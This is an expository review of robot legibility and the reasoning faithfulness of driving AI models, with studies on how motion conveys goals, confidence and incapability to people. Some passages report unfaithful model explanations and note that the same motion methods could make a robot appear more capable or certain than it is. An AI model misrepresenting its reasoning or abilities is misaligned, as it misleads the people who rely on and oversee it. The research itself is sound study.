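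In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves what the robot does, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how it selects its actions. A model's written reasoning can improve its driving without accurately describing how it chose its actions.

One way to test faithfulness is to change the reason and see whether the action changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the scene the same, edited the reasoning text and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing alone, then compared the rest with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

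For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by an average of 16 per cent of the camera effect. Changing the text's meaning moved it by only 3 per cent. The path seems to depend on some text being present, but only slightly on what the text says. Alpamayo-1.5, from NVIDIA, was more sensitive to meaning, but even its largest response was 19 per cent of the camera effect.

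Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path did so in only 71 of 155. The measure is rough, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left may end up on the left. Still, a person would learn almost nothing from Alpamayo-1.5's text about which side the car would end up on.

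AutoVLA's text is a good guide to the car's direction, even though changing the text's meaning hardly affects the path. This may be because the text and the path both come from the camera images. A passenger can use such text to tell where the car is going, but an engineer who corrects it probably won't change the car's behaviour much.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images an object that the model had given as its reason. The model's new explanation no longer treated the object as present, but the planned path did not always match that explanation. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives examples of the opposite failure, in which a small change to the car's position in the text input left the reasoning correct but made the planned path unsafe.

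Understanding a scene doesn't guarantee good driving either. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Scores on these questions were almost unrelated to how accurately the models predicted the car's path (a correlation of −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasons with contradictory ones. Alpamayo-1.5's path never changed, and OpenREAD's changed only without visual input.

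Training can make reasons and actions agree more often. Foutter and colleagues trained one model to detect contradictions between the scene, a driving model's stated reason and its path, then rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the driving model's output passed all the consistency checks 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model rewarded only for matching human drivers' paths. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. A simpler method, which rewarded reasons that resembled an expert's, reached 57 per cent.

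These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the detector's training data and judged the results. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since a model could give a perfectly consistent explanation and still choose its path by other means. They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6 per cent of these, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, and both models failed in more than 90 per cent of the 66.

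Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the written reasoning of one model for handling objects does drive its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) offers a way to measure this dependence step by step, by comparing the action a robot chooses after only part of its reasoning with the one it chooses after all of it. If the two are the same, the later steps made no difference to the action.

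A robot can write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese. Their system generates several possible action sequences, simulates each one, and has a vision-language model choose the sequence whose outcome best matches the written plan. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. Someone working beside the arm mainly needs to know which object it will pick up, so the check is useful even though it doesn't show that the plan caused the action.

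## Showing what a robot values, how sure it is and what it cannot do

Someone working beside a robot arm may need to know not only which object it will pick up, but also whether it is sure it has found the right one and whether it is strong enough to lift it. A passenger in a self-driving car already knows the destination, but may not know whether the car will brake or speed up when another car is in the way. A robot can show such things through its behaviour, much as it shows a goal.

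### One formula for anything hidden

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, uses the symbol θ for whatever the observer can't see. It could be the robot's goal, the weight it gives to safety, or how confident it is. The observer infers θ with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

As in the maze model, a behaviour is more probable given θ if it would work well for a robot with that θ. The robot works out what the observer would infer from each behaviour open to it and picks the one that makes P(true θ | behaviour) highest. When θ is a goal, this produces the legible motion in the example of the arm and the cups.

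Chandra and colleagues call this *inverse inverse planning*, because it chooses actions for what an inverse planner will infer from them. In their animations of the robot and the cheese, an average of 73 per cent of viewers said the robot was helping, compared with 6 per cent when it followed its best plan. (That is a factor of about twelve, although the paper's introduction gives nine.) For a robot that was indifferent to the cheese, the two methods did about equally well, at 73 and 75 per cent, because a robot that ignores the cheese already looks indifferent.

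The method works just as well when the θ it conveys is false. Chandra and colleagues also animated a hopping lamp dragging a light box up a hill, and had the program choose movements that would make a viewer think the box was heavy. Of the 35 viewers, 96 per cent judged it heavier than a box of the same weight that the lamp dragged normally, and 69 per cent judged it heavier than a box that really was five times as heavy. A robot could use the same method to look more capable or more certain than it is.

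Even an honest robot may sometimes do better to withhold information. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) considers a robot that may or may not be able to reach the larger blocks in a shared task. It proves that hiding whether it can is sometimes the best policy, even though the person and the robot want the same outcome. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but it means that revealing θ should not be a goal in itself. Dragan similarly notes that engineers in most of this work explicitly reward the robot for communicating, whereas ideally it would communicate because this helps with the task.

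Teachers have a similar problem to solve. In Dragan's example of a simple maze with two equally valuable places, an expert goes straight to the nearer one, and a learner may never find out about the other. A good teacher visits both. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a search for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner could work out what the demonstrator values. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the engineers' name for inferring rewards from behaviour.)

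A legible robot arm changes how it moves in order to communicate. A robot that teaches by example can instead behave exactly as usual and choose only which situations people see it in.

### Driving situations that reveal a car's priorities

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) took this approach with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. On an empty road, a cautious car and a bold one drive identically, so a passenger can't tell which kind the car is. The passenger learns much more from seeing it speed up and cut in just ahead of another car.

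The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features, including how close it gets to the other car, how hard it accelerates and how far it ends up from where it should be. The program assumes that the passenger knows which features matter but not their weights, θ. It searches 21,216 situations, each with three lanes and one other car, for the example that would most increase the passenger's belief in the true weights. It then looks for the next most useful example, and stops after ten or when another would not help.

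The most useful example depends on how precisely the passenger can judge what they see. The table illustrates this with three possible cars.

| Situation | Cautious car | Moderate car | Bold car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Passes at 3.2 metres | Passes at 3.1 metres | Passes at 3.0 metres |
| Narrow gap | Merges behind | Merges behind | Merges in front |

An observer with perfect eyesight and unlimited ability to calculate could identify the bold car in either situation. A real passenger can't see a difference of ten centimetres and would learn only from the narrow gap. A program that assumes perfect inference would not favour the narrow gap. In the study, that program chose one example and stopped, because in theory it ruled out every other set of weights.

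Huang and colleagues compared this model with five others, in which the passenger's inferences are less exact. The five differed in how the passenger judges whether two paths are alike, and in whether a poor match rules out a set of weights or only makes it less likely. The researchers recruited 191 people online and analysed the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples chosen under one of the models, participants saw six new situations and picked which of four paths the car would take in each. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and this rating was their score, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

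The best model ruled out a set of weights only if a car with those weights would have taken a path clearly far from the one shown. People who saw its examples scored higher than those who saw the single example (p = 0.025). But the researchers had picked the best of five models before making this comparison, which made a chance result more likely. People who saw the best model's examples did not score reliably higher than 28 people in a follow-up who watched eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). The other models did little better than assuming perfect inference, so allowing for human imprecision helps only if the robot models the right kind of imprecision.

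### What the timing of a movement conveys

A robot can also follow the same path and vary only how soon it reaches each point. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm carry a cup from a table to a handover position with 20 different timings. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot and guess what was in the cup, without suggesting any answers. Many descriptions were about how competent or confident the robot seemed, and the guesses about the cup's contents implied different weights.

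Another 40 people then rated four of the timings, fast and slow, each with and without a pause. A pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent but had no clear effect on how heavy the cup seemed. Moving faster made the robot seem more confident and the cup lighter, but barely changed how competent the robot seemed. In another experiment, repeated changes of speed made the robot seem less confident and competent. If the robot changed speed, it did best to start fast and slow down.

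Zhou and colleagues then looked for costs that would explain these judgements, using the same kind of formula as for legible paths:

P(timing | path, θ) ∝ exp(−λ × C(timing))

The number λ sets how strongly people expect the robot to keep C low. For weight, C combines the time taken with the object's momentum, which is its mass times its speed. For illustration, suppose that λ = 1 and C is the sum of time and momentum. The cup has a mass of 1 or 4, and the arm can move it in one second at speed 1 or in two seconds at speed 0.5. With the light cup, C is 1 + 1 = 2 for the fast movement and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the slow one. With the heavy cup, C is 5 for the fast movement and 4 for the slow one. An observer who at first thinks the two masses equally likely should be 66 per cent sure that the cup is heavy after a slow movement and 30 per cent sure after a fast one.

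To judge the robot's confidence, the observer imagines that it looks at its surroundings as it moves and sees better when it moves slowly. C is then the time taken plus a penalty for how uncertain the robot remains at the end. A robot that starts unsure has more to gain from stopping to look, so the observer can treat a pause as evidence that the robot is unsure.

The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence and 0.93 with their ratings of weight. These figures come from only eight timings, and the researchers tuned the models to the same ratings. The same tuning on random data gave correlations of 0.30 and 0.18, which suggests that the models capture something real. Zhou and colleagues left for later the inverse inverse step, in which a robot chooses its own timing to convey a given θ, so they did not test whether people would understand the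 timing it chose.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, added retreats, sideways looks and shivers to the pauses. They designed four animated arm movements by hand, with advice from movement experts. For each movement, they asked 55 people to choose from six options, including "none" and "other". Random guessing would have given about nine correct answers per movement.

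| Intended state | What the arm does on its way to the object | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Approaches directly, with one pause | 47 |
| Curious | Turns to look sideways, with two pauses | 29 |
| Hesitant | Pauses five times and backs away slowly three times | 34 |
| Fearful | Pauses four times, backs away once abruptly and shivers | 38 |

People saw all four videos at once and could compare them, which someone beside a single robot can't do. Another 14 people took the hesitant arm for a fearful one. This confusion could matter, since a colleague might wait for a hesitant robot but look for danger if it seemed afraid. The movements also don't show what the robot is unsure about. An arm that hesitates between two cups may have failed to recognise either, or may not know which one the person wants.

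### Showing what the robot tried to do

Sometimes a robot detects partway through a task that it can't finish. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the gripper closes on it and nothing else happens. A person watching can't tell whether the robot meant to lift the cup or push it, or whether its battery has run out.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, have the robot continue the task with the rest of its body. The hand stays where it got stuck, while the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction in which the hand would have gone. A robot that can't lift a cup raises its elbow, and one that can't push a shelf moves its body towards it. A program finds this movement by minimising:

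mismatch with the hand's intended movement + a penalty for jerky motion

It considers only movements that keep the hand in place and avoid collisions. The calculation takes half a second, or a few seconds if the base can move, so the robot can do it when needed.

This method makes the robot's movement resemble the successful one, rather than explicitly modelling what the observer believes. The researchers had to find out by trial and error which kind of resemblance people would understand. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift made the elbow go down. Copying where each part of the arm would have gone made the robot swing to the left when it was trying to push. A movement that is technically closer to the successful one can therefore be harder to understand.

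Two preliminary studies, each with 60 people, favoured a fast attempt followed by a slower return, repeated three times. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the others saw the robot back away from the point of failure and return to it three times, with the same timing. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The gain was largest for pushing, since a hand that closes on a cup already suggests lifting.

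People found the reason for the failure harder to identify. On average, the correct reason rose from third place out of five to second. Some of the remaining confusion was harmless, because the list included both a cup that is too heavy and a robot that is too weak, and people can't tell these apart from the movement. When participants later compared the two robots directly, they were more willing to help the one with the new movements.

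The method covers only failures in which the hand can't move any further. It wouldn't help the arm whose camera can't see glass, because raising an elbow doesn't show people what the camera fails to detect.

### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

When a user steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps, θ is the robot's belief about the *user's* goal. If the user can't tell what the robot has inferred, they may keep steering after it has identified their goal, or notice too late that it hasn't.

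*Legible Shared Autonomy* scores each action the robot could take next:

legibility = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most likely rival)

An action that fits both goals equally well scores zero, and one that is three times as probable for the inferred goal as for the other scores 1.1. The robot multiplies this score by a weight, adds a measure of how close the action brings it to the goal, and picks the action with the highest total. It scores only the next action, not a whole path, so it can respond at once when the user does something unexpected.

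The robot also takes more control as it becomes more certain. While it is at most 60 per cent sure of the goal, the user's joystick controls 60 per cent of the movement. Close to the goal, this share falls to 40 per cent when the robot is 80 per cent sure and to 20 per cent when it is certain. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Each trial paused halfway, and the participants said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

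| Weight on legibility | Felt understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Rating of collaboration (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 4.3 |
| Medium | 96% | 96% | 7.0 |
| High | 99% | 99% | 7.0 |

Without legible motion, people were hardly better than chance at naming the target. The high-legibility setting was slightly clearer than the medium one but did not improve collaboration, and some participants found it too assertive.

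Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, they moved the joystick 27 per cent less, but the average trial took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra second seems worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

These results show that people can see which goal the robot has inferred, but not that they can see how sure it is. Nobody asked participants about the robot's confidence, and control shifted according to the same rule in every condition. The researchers also did not test a robot that is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to spot, but the robot would have taken more control by then, so the mistake would be harder to correct.

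### When the robot misjudges its observer

All these methods depend on predicting what people will conclude, and a wrong prediction can leave people worse off than if the robot had shown them nothing. In the driving study, people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. In situations where it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

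The robot's model assumes that a passenger who is shown a close merge learns how the car weighs speed against safety, and can then work out when a gap would be too small. But a passenger who simply expects the car to repeat what it did before will be alarmed when it brakes.

Huang and colleagues responded by making the program show at least one example of each strategy, such as merging in front and merging behind. The best model's examples then did better than random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not do better, so the observer model still seemed to help.

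*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise assumes that the learner knows everything about the robot's task except the reward weights. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), Narayan studied how people learn in practice. Participants watched two simulated robots cross a grid, one of them delivering a package and avoiding costly squares, and then predicted the robots' routes in new grids. Of the 25 who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly wrote about costs and rewards, as the model assumes. Four mostly restated the task, three mostly described how confident or confused they were, two mostly copied what they had seen, and one fitted none of these groups.

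Participants who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robots better than the others. Narayan takes this as support for the usual model, and it is some support, although what people write may not reflect how they decided. The model also described two in five participants poorly. Asking people to explain their predictions or correct a wrong route made no reliable difference to how well they predicted, but with 39 participants in three groups, the study could easily have missed an effect.

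A robot can ask the person watching it to predict what it will do, then use the answer to update its idea of that person and choose the next example. The teaching program behind Narayan's study can adapt to each learner this way, but everyone in the study saw the same examples.

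## Measured effects on working together

Most experiments described so far tested whether people could guess what a robot was doing, often from a video. Someone working with a robot also has their own job to do and must decide when a guess is good enough to act on. A clearer movement helps that person only if it lets them start sooner, finish sooner or work with less effort.

### What researchers measure

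Researchers call a well-coordinated collaboration *fluent*. In *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction*, fluency means a highly coordinated meshing of the activities that a person and a robot share. No single number captures this, so studies usually combine several measures:

- *Coordination time* runs from the start of the robot's movement until the person has inferred its goal.
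- *Total task time* runs from the same moment until the task, or the person's part of it, is finished.
- *Concurrent motion* is the time during which the person and the robot are both moving. Its counterpart is *idle time*, when one of them is waiting.
- *Rated fluency* is how far people agree with statements such as "The human-robot team worked fluently together."
- *Workload* is how demanding or frustrating people say the task was.
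- *Smoothness* describes the person's own motion. Someone who keeps speeding up, slowing down or swerving has a less smooth path.

These measures often improve together. In *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands*, a person and a robot who took strict turns had the most idle time, the least concurrent activity and the longest total time. But a large gain on one measure can bring only a small gain on another. Suppose a robot takes 10 seconds to fetch a cup for a customer's order, and a person needs 6 seconds to fetch what goes in it. If the person infers the right cup after 3 seconds, they finish after 9. If a clearer movement cuts this coordination time by a third, to 2 seconds, they finish after 8, only 11 per cent sooner. Looking back at the robot for half a second would halve that saving. The customer waits 10 seconds either way, because the order isn't complete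 until the cup arrives.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Coordination time ended when the person named the right colour or started reaching for the right ingredients.

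Each round had four orders. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they had to guess only in the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, so with any sensible motion it was easy to tell which one the robot was reaching for. The back cups were closer together and farther from the robot, so the researchers used the third order as the test. After a practice round, each person did one round with functional motion, one with predictable motion and one with legible motion, in a varying sequence. All the reaches took the same time.

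In the third order, coordination took 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and it took longest with functional motion. Seventeen of the 18 people inferred the goal sooner from the legible reach than from the predictable one. In the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the model of legible motion predicts when the goals are far apart.

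Total task time was clearly shorter with predictable than with functional motion, but the further gain from legible motion was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Video recordings suggested that this was because some people identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had gained.

Legible motion may still have saved people a little time, since 15 of the 18 finished sooner with it. If the kind of motion made no difference, a result like this would occur less than one time in a hundred. The published test seems to treat the 54 results as coming from 54 different people, which makes a small but consistent gain harder to detect. Even a real gain would not have made the orders ready sooner, because the robot took longer over its part than the person did.

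Twelve of the 18 people preferred legible motion. Functional motion scored reliably worst on ratings of fluency, comfort, trust and the robot's capability. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, especially on fluency, but none of these differences was significant. People felt equally safe with both.

The poor results for functional motion may overstate how badly it usually performs. A functional planner finds its path partly by random sampling, so it can produce many different paths for the same reach. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set for each reach and used the least legible one. This shows how much harm an unlucky path can do, but it also makes legible and predictable motion look better by comparison. The comparison between legible and predictable motion doesn't have this problem. If anything, it was biased towards predictable motion, because the robot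 moved predictably in the practice round.

### How people explained the movements afterwards

After the task, participants tended to rate the legible reach as closer to what they would have expected than the predictable reach. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were highly correlated (0.91). Some called the legible reach "direct" or "efficient", and some mistakenly said that the predictable reach had started towards the wrong cup.

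Dragan and colleagues think that people rationalised the movements, so that the reach that made their job easier came to seem like the natural one. To check this, the researchers ran the 16-person online test described earlier, in which most people chose the predictable reach when they did not have to coordinate with the robot.

This fits the explanation but is only weak evidence for it. The majority may have been due to chance, and the online group differed from the first in other ways, since they watched videos and thought about the reach they expected before seeing either one. A safer conclusion is that a questionnaire completed after a task may record how well the task went rather than what people expected beforehand.

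People also read intentions into the functional motion. Some thought the robot was searching before it settled on a cup, one said it had "tricked" them, and another thought it had its own agenda. One person preferred this motion to the other two, and a couple rated it the most intelligent. The planner only computed a path to the cup that avoided collisions. People who assume that an actor moves efficiently have to find a reason for a detour, and a hidden aim is an obvious candidate.

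### Meeting a robot in a hallway

The person filling tea orders needed to know the robot's goal. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway can usually see where it is heading and needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested whether this changes what a robot should show. In the first of the two studies in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them, using a different strategy in each of five rounds:

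- *Destination*: the robot made it as clear as possible which end of the hallway it was going to.
- *Fixed side*: the robot steered towards one side, chosen at random before the round.
- *Adaptive side*: the robot predicted which side the person would take and steered towards the other.
- *Social Momentum*: the robot exaggerated whichever passing side was emerging from both their movements.
- *No signal*: the robot only tried to reach its destination efficiently and avoid a collision.

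The table gives the average results. People rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales. "Early clearance" is how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart.

| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Early clearance | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 seconds | 23% |
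| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 seconds | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 seconds | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 seconds | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 seconds | 9% |

People rated the two strategies that adapted to them as significantly more competent than the other three. They also reported less mental demand, physical demand and frustration with these two than with the destination strategy. All three passing-side strategies led to smoother walking, measured by average acceleration, than showing the destination or giving no signal. Adapting the side did not make walking significantly smoother than keeping it fixed, and no strategy significantly changed how much people turned.

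The destination strategy probably did worst because it emphasised something people already knew. In a hallway, the most efficient path to one end is also the clearest sign that the robot is going there, so this strategy rewarded the robot for driving straight ahead. Participants complained that it ignored where they were. Showing the destination might still be worthwhile in a large hall with many exits.

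People also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot wanted to go, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five strategies. The wording may be part of the reason, because "where the robot wants to go" could easily mean the end of the hallway, which was obvious throughout. Goyal and colleagues also analysed the two behavioural measures in the last columns of the table. These show that encounters went differently, but not exactly why, because a robot that swerves early increases the clearance even if the person has inferred nothing.

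In the adaptive strategies, the robot not only signalled a side but also left people the side they seemed to want. The fixed-side strategy helps to separate these two effects, because the robot chose its side without regard to the person. Clearance still came almost a second earlier than with no signal, but people did not rate the robot as any more competent. This suggests that committing early to a side helps people get past the robot, and that adapting to them improves their opinion of it.

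### When the person is distracted

For the second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people, who did the same task while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The participants completed three rounds, one with each adaptive strategy and one with no signal. The researchers compared this group with the participants in the first study, so they did not randomly assign people to be distracted or attentive.

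The distraction raised people's ratings of mental demand to 8.6 on a 21-point scale, from 4.1 in the first study, and slowed their walking to 0.96 metres per second, from 1.11. The table compares early clearance and the robot's share of the avoiding in the two studies.

| Strategy | Clearance, attentive | Clearance, distracted | Robot's share, attentive | Robot's share, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
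| Social Momentum | 1.63 seconds | 2.35 seconds | 23% | 24% |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 seconds | 1.78 seconds | 19% | 23% |
| No signal | 0.28 seconds | 0.81 seconds | 14% | 20% |

Among distracted people, both adaptive strategies still led to reliably earlier clearance than no signal, and the robot still did more of the avoiding. People also walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal, and the adaptive side strategy showed a similar but non-significant advantage. Yet none of the ratings differed significantly between strategies. Distracted people's ratings varied less than attentive people's, perhaps because they noticed too little about the robot to tell the rounds apart.

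Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence of this on any measure. In a further analysis, Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness over no signal grew with walking speed. Among distracted people, the advantage was 0.12 metres per second squared at a fairly slow pace, 0.19 at a medium pace and 0.25 at a fairly fast pace. Among attentive people, it was significant only at the fairly fast pace, where it was 0.17. The overall test for such a pattern was not significant, so the pattern is only a hypothesis for another study to test.

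The researchers suggest that distracted people may respond to simple movement cues without consciously working out what the robot intends. This is plausible, but a robot that gets out of the way also makes walking easier for someone who has not noticed it.

### Motion compared with words, lights and gaze

Robots can also announce what they are about to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 online participants short videos of the four-legged robot Spot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, participants were right about 14 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among the six possible answers. Accuracy rose to 44 per cent with movements such as leaning or bowing, 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with speech and 88 per cent with written text.

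The test was much easier with words than with movements, because the robot displayed or spoke phrases such as "turning left" and "Turn Left" was one of the answers. No program had optimised the body movements for an observer, so the result doesn't show how well the best legible motion would have done, though it would have to do much better than these movements to match the words.

People were right three times as often with the body movements as with no signal, but they were slightly less confident (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). Legible motion should make an observer both quick and confident, so these movements only partly succeeded. Average confidence was above 5.5 with text or speech. People were no more accurate with several signals at once than with the best single signal. When signals contradicted each other, confidence dropped more if one of them was a body movement.

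In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to convey five messages, including that it was about to turn and that it needed attention. One used only a strip of coloured lights, and the other used a small humanoid robot mounted on top that could look, point and speak. They tested both with 100 people online and then with 139 visitors to a museum in Munich.

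People found the humanoid's signals clearer and easier to understand than the lights. They understood the robot less well in the museum than online, especially when it used lights, and were less confident about what it meant. The lights were at some disadvantage because a pulsing red light stood for both an internal error and a blocked path, while the humanoid said which it was. The humanoid also spoke in four of the five messages, so the main comparison can't show how much its gaze and gestures contributed.

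Speech may well have produced most of the effect, because gaze alone does not always work better than lights. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) cites an experiment in which people passing a robot were more comfortable, and understood its direction better, when it used indicator lights than when it used gaze.

The effect of one movement cue can also depend on others. In Kebüde and colleagues' study of a simulated arm, exaggerating the path delayed people's correct guesses on average whenever the arm kept its usual grasp. When the arm also changed how it grasped the bottle, every combination that included exaggeration did better than no cues. So testing exaggeration by itself could lead researchers to reject a cue that would have helped as part of a more natural movement.

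None of these studies compared legible motion with speech during a task like filling tea orders. A robot that said "blue" as it started to reach would probably have reduced coordination time more than any movement could. But motion needs no shared language, works in a noisy room and doesn't interrupt a conversation. A robot that reaches for things hundreds of times a day might do best to speak only when its movement can't make the goal clear.

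### Robots that adapt to people's movements

Teams can also coordinate better if the robot does more of the inferring. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), 196 people online each worked through sets of five or six tasks with virtual robots. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, while others needed both at once. The *fixed* robot kept to its original plan unless that became unworkable. The *reactive* robot replanned each time the person reached a target. The *predictive* robot inferred the target while the person was still moving, using Bayes' rule and a softmax model, and replanned straight away.

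The predictive robot was wrong about the person's target 27 per cent of the time. Even so, teams finished an average of 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the reactive robot, and 0.52 seconds sooner with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. For half the participants, the predictive robot had direct access to the person's choice and made no mistakes. This version saved 0.69 seconds compared with the reactive robot, so imperfect inference achieved about two thirds of the possible gain.

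Mistakes caused few problems because the robot kept updating its guess and many wrong guesses were harmless. Problems arose mainly when both partners went for the same task, which happened 8.6 per cent of the time with the predictive robot that could make mistakes and 14.6 per cent with the reactive one. People rated this predictive robot 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale, and their preference for predictive robots grew with experience.

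However, participants only clicked on a target, and a program then moved their character there along a preset curve. The robot was therefore interpreting the program's movements rather than a person's. The clock also stopped while participants were deciding, so the recorded times don't include any hesitation.

*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared two versions of a robot that worked close to people. The adaptive version planned its movements around the person, and the other took the shortest path. With the adaptive version, people finished the task 5.57 per cent faster. The robot spent 17.3 per cent less time idle, and the person 2.96 per cent less. The two stayed 15.1 per cent farther apart, even though they moved at the same time 19.9 per cent more. People also felt safer and more comfortable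 with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

A robot that adapts to people can feel less safe than one that doesn't. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, a robot arm that replanned its path around the person was more productive than one on a fixed path, but people ranked the fixed-path arm as feeling safer. The fixed-path arm was more predictable but also moved more slowly, and either could explain the ranking. The researchers expect replanning to improve productivity only when a person blocks the arm for at least a few seconds, since the arm can simply wait out shorter interruptions.

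A robot that changes course to avoid people can be hard for them to predict. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that not knowing where the robot will go next can make workers anxious. In their system, a device signals the robot's planned path to the worker by touch. This combines both directions of inference, since the robot responds to the person and the person knows how it will respond.

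Unhelkar (2018) notes that robots in shared assembly cells have to stop working whenever a person enters the shared area, and presents a car assembly robot that instead predicts people's movements and plans around them. But a robot may have little to adapt to where someone has scheduled all the work in advance. Liu and colleagues cite a study of manufacturing tasks in which people preferred the robot to take the lead and give them instructions.

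### From short sessions to daily work

The most consistent result is that people coordinate earlier when a robot's motion shows them something they need to know and don't already know. This happened with an arm reaching for cups that stood close together and with a wheeled robot in a hallway, but not when the cups were far apart or when the hallway robot emphasised an obvious destination. People also tend to prefer robots that are easier to coordinate with, although their ratings are a less sensitive measure than their behaviour.

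The evidence that these methods help people finish sooner is weaker. The time saved by legible motion in the tea-order study was not significant, and people who steered a robot arm with a joystick took about a second longer with legible motion, although they had to steer less. Robots that adapted to people saved time, but only about half a second per round in the virtual task and under 6 per cent in Lasota and Shah's experiment. For most jobs, less effort and fewer awkward moments seem better reasons to use these methods than speed.

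Effects may also shrink as conditions become more realistic. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, legible motion reduced people's joystick effort by 47 per cent in simulation but by 27 per cent with a real arm. The museum visitors likewise understood the wheeled robot less well than people online did. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that earlier user studies of legible arm motion took place in simple, uncluttered scenes, whereas on a crowded table an arm that curves away from one object often moves towards another.

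Mistakes also carried little risk in the laboratory. The hallway robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of the participants' walking speed. In the tea-order study, most people kept working beside an arm that was moving erratically, and Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made them trust it too much. People might be more cautious around a faster or heavier robot. Legible movement might then help them more, or they might wait for the robot to finish no matter how it moved.

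Short sessions also can't show what happens once people get used to a robot. Participants in the tea-order study filled only four orders with each kind of motion, and each round in the hallway lasted about 80 seconds. With more practice, people might stop looking back to check a legible robot, and inferring its goal early would then shorten their total time. They might also learn to tell predictable reaches apart by their small differences, so exaggerating the motion would help less.

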